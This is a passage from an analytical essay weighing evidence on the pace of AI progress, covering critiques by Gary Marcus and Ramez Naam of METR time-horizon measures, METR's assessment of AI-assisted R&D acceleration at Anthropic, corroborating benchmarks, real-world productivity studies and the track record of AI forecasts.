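Some skeptics accept the measurements but dispute what follows from them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours. He objects that 50% success is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is reliability. He also points out that models still have a lot of room for improvement on METR's tasks at 80% or 95% success.

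One model release supports him well. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so anyone who needed 80% success would have seen little progress.

The best reply to Marcus's objection is that the 80% horizon later rose too. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, nearly seven times the earlier figure. The ratio is rough because METR changed its task suite and corrected its curve in between, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Over a longer period, Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at both success levels. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against claims about what people can delegate today,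 but weaker against claims about the pace of progress.

METR agrees with him on delegation, and adds in its January note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if an AI system needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing the rest by hand.

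Marcus's other main objection is to using software tasks to measure AI in general. A 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can do most things a person does in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR's much shorter horizons for visual computer use show that he is right about the level of ability. But some conclusions depend only on software ability. Much of AI research is programming, so models that program better could speed up AI development even if they can't follow a film.

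He also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, not from larger models. Employers have no reason to care about the source, but it matters for forecasting because gains from better tools may run out at a different time than gains from more training.

Marcus compares people who extrapolate the chart to parents who expect a baby to keep doubling its weight every few months until college. The comparison works because we know how much adults weigh. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, so the argument shows that the doubling must end but not when. His forecast is more useful because it is specific enough to turn out wrong. He expects Claude Mythos Preview to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can complete.

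### Naam on level and rate

Naam accepts that AI is improving very fast, but doubts that it is about to improve itself in a runaway loop. This loop, often called recursive self-improvement, is one in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last one did. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself.

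One of Naam's arguments separates the level of ability from its rate of growth. If an index rises by 14 points every year, each new model sets a record, but progress isn't speeding up. A self-reinforcing loop would make the yearly gain grow. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam sees no sign of such acceleration yet.

Epoch AI's tests found faster progress since 2024 on three of four measures. That contradicts any claim that the rate has never risen, but it doesn't refute Naam's point about the loop. Progress seems to have sped up once, in 2024, and then continued at a steady, faster pace. Reasoning models could have caused that even if AI didn't help build them.

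A better reply appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

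The choice of models explains part of the disagreement with Naam. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's data also include newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, and these don't fit that pattern.

When a chart includes unreleased models, the choice of dates can distort the trend. Suppose older models are dated by their release and the newest by the end of their training, which comes three months before release on average. A chart covering one year would then contain 15 months of progress, so progress would appear to have sped up by 25% even if its pace had not changed. For a fair comparison, every model must be dated in the same way.

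*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speedup look larger than it is.

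Outsiders can't resolve these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did conclude that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That counts against the suspicion a skeptic might have that a company preparing to sell shares is exaggerating its progress.

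The Bayesian calculation, done on logarithms because the speedup is a ratio, shows roughly how far this evidence should move a reader. Someone who expected a speedup of 1.2, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 1.8, would update to about 1.6 using METR's interval as it stands, or to about 1.4 after doubling the standard error to allow for the choice of models and analysis. Either way, they should now think that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but by less than a factor of two, which falls well short of showing a runaway loop.

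### OpenAI's real research tasks

Naam's other argument uses OpenAI's records of its own research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam puts the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026. He compares it with three figures for coding tasks:

| 80% horizon | Length | Multiple of OpenAI's 15 minutes |
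|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, inferred from its Epoch index score | about 4 hours | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, inferred from its Epoch index score | about 11 hours | 44 |

Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is far too wide for that alone to explain. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

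The gap in level is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of a real assignment, but it is weaker evidence about how fast the horizons are growing. If both horizons doubled every four months, a 12-fold gap would mean that real research trails the benchmark by about 14 months.

Naam also notes that the results for July were similar to those for the whole seven months, but this is weaker evidence of slow growth than it seems. If the horizon doubled every four months and the tasks were spread evenly over the seven months, July's horizon should have been about 1.7 times the average, or 25 minutes instead of 15. OpenAI sorted the tasks into broad ranges of length, so a difference of that size would be hard to see. Researchers may also have given better models harder tasks of the same length. The slow growth that Naam later found through October deserves more weight, because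 a longer period makes it easier to tell slow growth from fast.

### When does a second measure count?

A second measure is useful if it could have disagreed with the first. In the example with an expected rise of 9 points, suppose a second study also finds a rise of 15 points, with a standard error of 5. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first study, the updated estimate rises from 11.3 to 12.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimate rises only to 11.5, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't rise at all.

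Measures that share tasks, models or assumptions have correlated errors. METR's 50% and 80% horizons share all three, since both come from the same runs and fitted curve. Two different benchmarks can still share a cause of error, such as developers training heavily on problems that a program can grade.

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, so a few unusual tasks affect it less than they affect METR's horizons. Its scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI scores that model at 167, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. Naam quotes Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months, or 116 days, which falls between METR's doubling-time estimates of 89 and 131 days.

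The two measures agree partly because any rule for converting one into the other has to be based on comparing them. The index is a better test of single jumps. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the index's existing trend, so this broader measure gave little support to the idea that the model was a sudden break.

The UK AI Security Institute provides a cross-check with different tasks by measuring how long a cybersecurity task AI models can complete (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Newer models exceeded even the faster trend.

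Cyber tasks could easily have shown slower progress than METR's suite, so this result adds real support for the claim that AI is improving quickly. But it comes from the same generation of models, it also measures tasks by how long they take humans, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. The result therefore supports the claim for checkable computer work, but adds little support for other kinds of work.

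One comparison that disagreed used SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, so if longer jobs are harder, models should have succeeded less often on the expensive ones. The METR researcher who wrote the January note still had no explanation for this. For a reader who relies on time horizons, the result is evidence against the assumption that human time measures difficulty everywhere.

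### Results from real work

Data from real work share the fewest assumptions with benchmarks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan describes their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

These figures are compatible with a large gain in coding ability. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else needed for a release stayed the same, and releases rose by 30%. Then coding must have been about 36% of the work:

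new time per release = 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77, and 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3

The rest would be design, testing, review and decisions about what to build. The calculation is only illustrative, because more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code. But if coding activity had stayed flat, the benchmarks would have been hard to believe. The small rise in releases counts against forecasts that assume production speeds up as much as coding does, rather than against the benchmarks.

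Real work is also hard to measure. The cleanest design assigns developers at random to work with or without AI. METR ran such experiments, but *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers have become so dependent on AI that they refuse to join the group without it. If those who benefit most are the most likely to refuse, the remaining volunteers will make AI look less useful than it is. METR believes productivity is improving but says it can no longer measure the effect reliably this way.

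Asking people directly is easier but much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The employees answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### The record of forecasts

Past forecasts show how wide a prior should be. Anyone can find examples that point in the direction they prefer.

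| Forecast | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | 33% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, speedup of AI development this year | 1.15 to 1.3 times | about 1.9 times, by METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute, first doubling time for cyber tasks | 8 months | 4.7 months, then faster |
| AI 2027, 80% horizon on coding tasks by July 2026 | about 11 hours | about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |

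LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is a set of difficult programming-contest problems. A score of 33% means the odds of solving one were three times what the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The second forecast came from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Zvi cites it as one of several that METR's findings overtook.

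AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Calling it right or wrong as a whole hides how much its accuracy depends on the measure. METR's last usable 80% horizon before the scenario's July date was less than a third of the forecast. However, a conversion from Epoch's index puts GPT-6 Astra at 11 hours in September, only two months late. OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes on research tasks would put actual progress much further behind the scenario. Zvi, though, considers METR's estimate of the speed of AI development itself several months ahead of the scenario.

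Long-range forecasts like this one are also very sensitive to assumptions that the data barely constrain. METR's January note mentions a setting in the AI Futures Project's model that controls how quickly the doubling time of the horizon shrinks. Changing this setting alone moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Forecasts from the same panel tend to be wrong together. If AI progresses faster than the panel expected, its forecasts will be too low on many benchmarks at once, so ten misses may be little more evidence than one. Memorable misses are also not a representative sample of forecasts, so judging a person or group fairly requires every forecast they made, with its date and stated uncertainty.

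The same caution applies to large revisions after a single report. When several forecasters shortened their timelines in November, Zvi asked in *Quickly, There's No Time* whether their views really depended so much on a few points on one graph. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up their work. METR's partly independent confirmation therefore gave readers who believed the companies less reason to revise than readers who had distrusted them.

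A forecaster's record can improve their prior. Suppose the reader who expected 9 points usually gives ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, but only half of those ranges have done so. For a bell curve, the true standard deviation is then about 1.9 times the stated one, or 7.6 points instead of 4. With this wider prior, the measured gain of 15 points should move the reader's estimate to about 13 points instead of 11.
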